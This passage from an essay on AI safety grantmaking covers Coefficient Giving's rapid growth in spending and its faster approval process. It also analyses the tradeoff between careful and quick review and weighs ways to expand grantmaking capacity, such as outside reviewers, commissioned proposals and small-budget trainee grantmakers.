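Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have said how many people it hired in the May round. In July, it announced that Caleb Watney had joined to run its public policy work, and advertised for more US policy grantmakers, whom it had also sought in May. It may have failed to fill the earlier posts, or Watney's arrival may have created new ones. In August, it was trying to hire recruiters.

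Its spending changed much more clearly. Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, writes in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and by September were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

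New hires can explain very little of that, since the organisation was still rejecting applicants in late June. Oehlsen says it shortened its investigations, removed steps from the approval process and gave bigger grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Staff approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation with him. He is founding an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. The organisation's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research group led by Geoffrey Irving.

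In May, it seemed that each missing grantmaker would leave tens of millions of dollars unspent, but a few months later largely the same staff were spending far more. The organisation can evidently achieve some of what Muehlhauser wanted from new staff through better procedures and larger grants. But Oehlsen says staff time is still the main limit, because the organisation's plans have also grown.

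Nobody yet knows whether the faster decisions are as good. Large grants to familiar groups are also the easiest way to spend more per grantmaker, so the totals don't show that small or unknown applicants now get a quicker answer.

### Other ways to get more judgement

One of Muehlhauser's readers asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring. Hazell replied in June that the field's funders already seemed to be investigating less thoroughly. Whether this is a good idea depends on how many of the proposals are worth funding. Suppose a team can review either 200 proposals a year carefully, judging 90 per cent correctly, or 600 quickly, judging 75 per cent correctly.

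| Share of proposals that are good | Type of review | Good ones approved | Bad ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Careful | 90 | 10 |
| 50% | Quick | 225 | 75 |
| 10% | Careful | 18 | 18 |
| 10% | Quick | 45 | 135 |

When half the proposals are good, quick review adds 135 good projects and 65 bad ones. If money is plentiful, this is worthwhile unless a bad project does more than twice as much harm as a good one does good. When only a tenth are good, quick review adds 27 good projects and 117 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad project does less than about a quarter as much harm as a good one does good. Lowering rigour therefore suits a funder with many strong applicants. It would be a poor way to handle a large influx of imitators, or to assess projects such as political campaigns that can do real damage if they go wrong.

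Academic funders commonly use outside reviewers, and a commenter wondered why AI safety funders don't use more of them. They could help with technical proposals, but the people best able to review those are often senior researchers who are already short of time. Many of these researchers also work for grantees or compete with applicants.

Another option is to divide the applicant's job. At present an applicant usually has to spot a gap, design a project and be the right person to run it. Sophie Kim, who is preparing a course for grantmakers, argues in *What's wrong with grantmaking* that different people could do each of these. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to lead the project, and then helps find someone who does. With the plan already written, a grantmaker would mainly have to judge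 whether the candidate could carry it out. This saves time only if good founders are willing to adopt somebody else's idea.

The most promising addition is to let more people practise with small budgets. Peter Slattery, replying to Muehlhauser, proposed that newcomers start with very small or part-time grantmaking and get larger budgets if they do well. He also suggested recruiting people with a record of accurate forecasts. A commenter on the 2019 essay proposed a version that needs no foundation. A hundred donors would each put $10,000 into one of ten lotteries, and each of the ten winners would have $100,000 to give away and a good reason to learn grantmaking.

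Each grant takes roughly the same legal and administrative work, whatever its size, so small grants cost more to process per dollar given. A $2,000 processing cost, for example, would be 20 per cent of a $10,000 grant but 0.2 per cent of a $1 million one. Trainees would therefore need simple rules and a shared office to handle payments.

Of the 1,500 people who applied to Coefficient Giving, it could give the 50 who came closest to being hired $100,000 each to allocate in their spare time. That would cost $5 million plus administration, about half of one per cent of a year's AI grants. Two years later, reviewers who didn't know who had chosen each grant could compare the results with those of small grants made by Coefficient Giving's own staff. If the two groups did equally well, Coefficient Giving would have good reason to lower its hiring bar and would already have candidates to contact.
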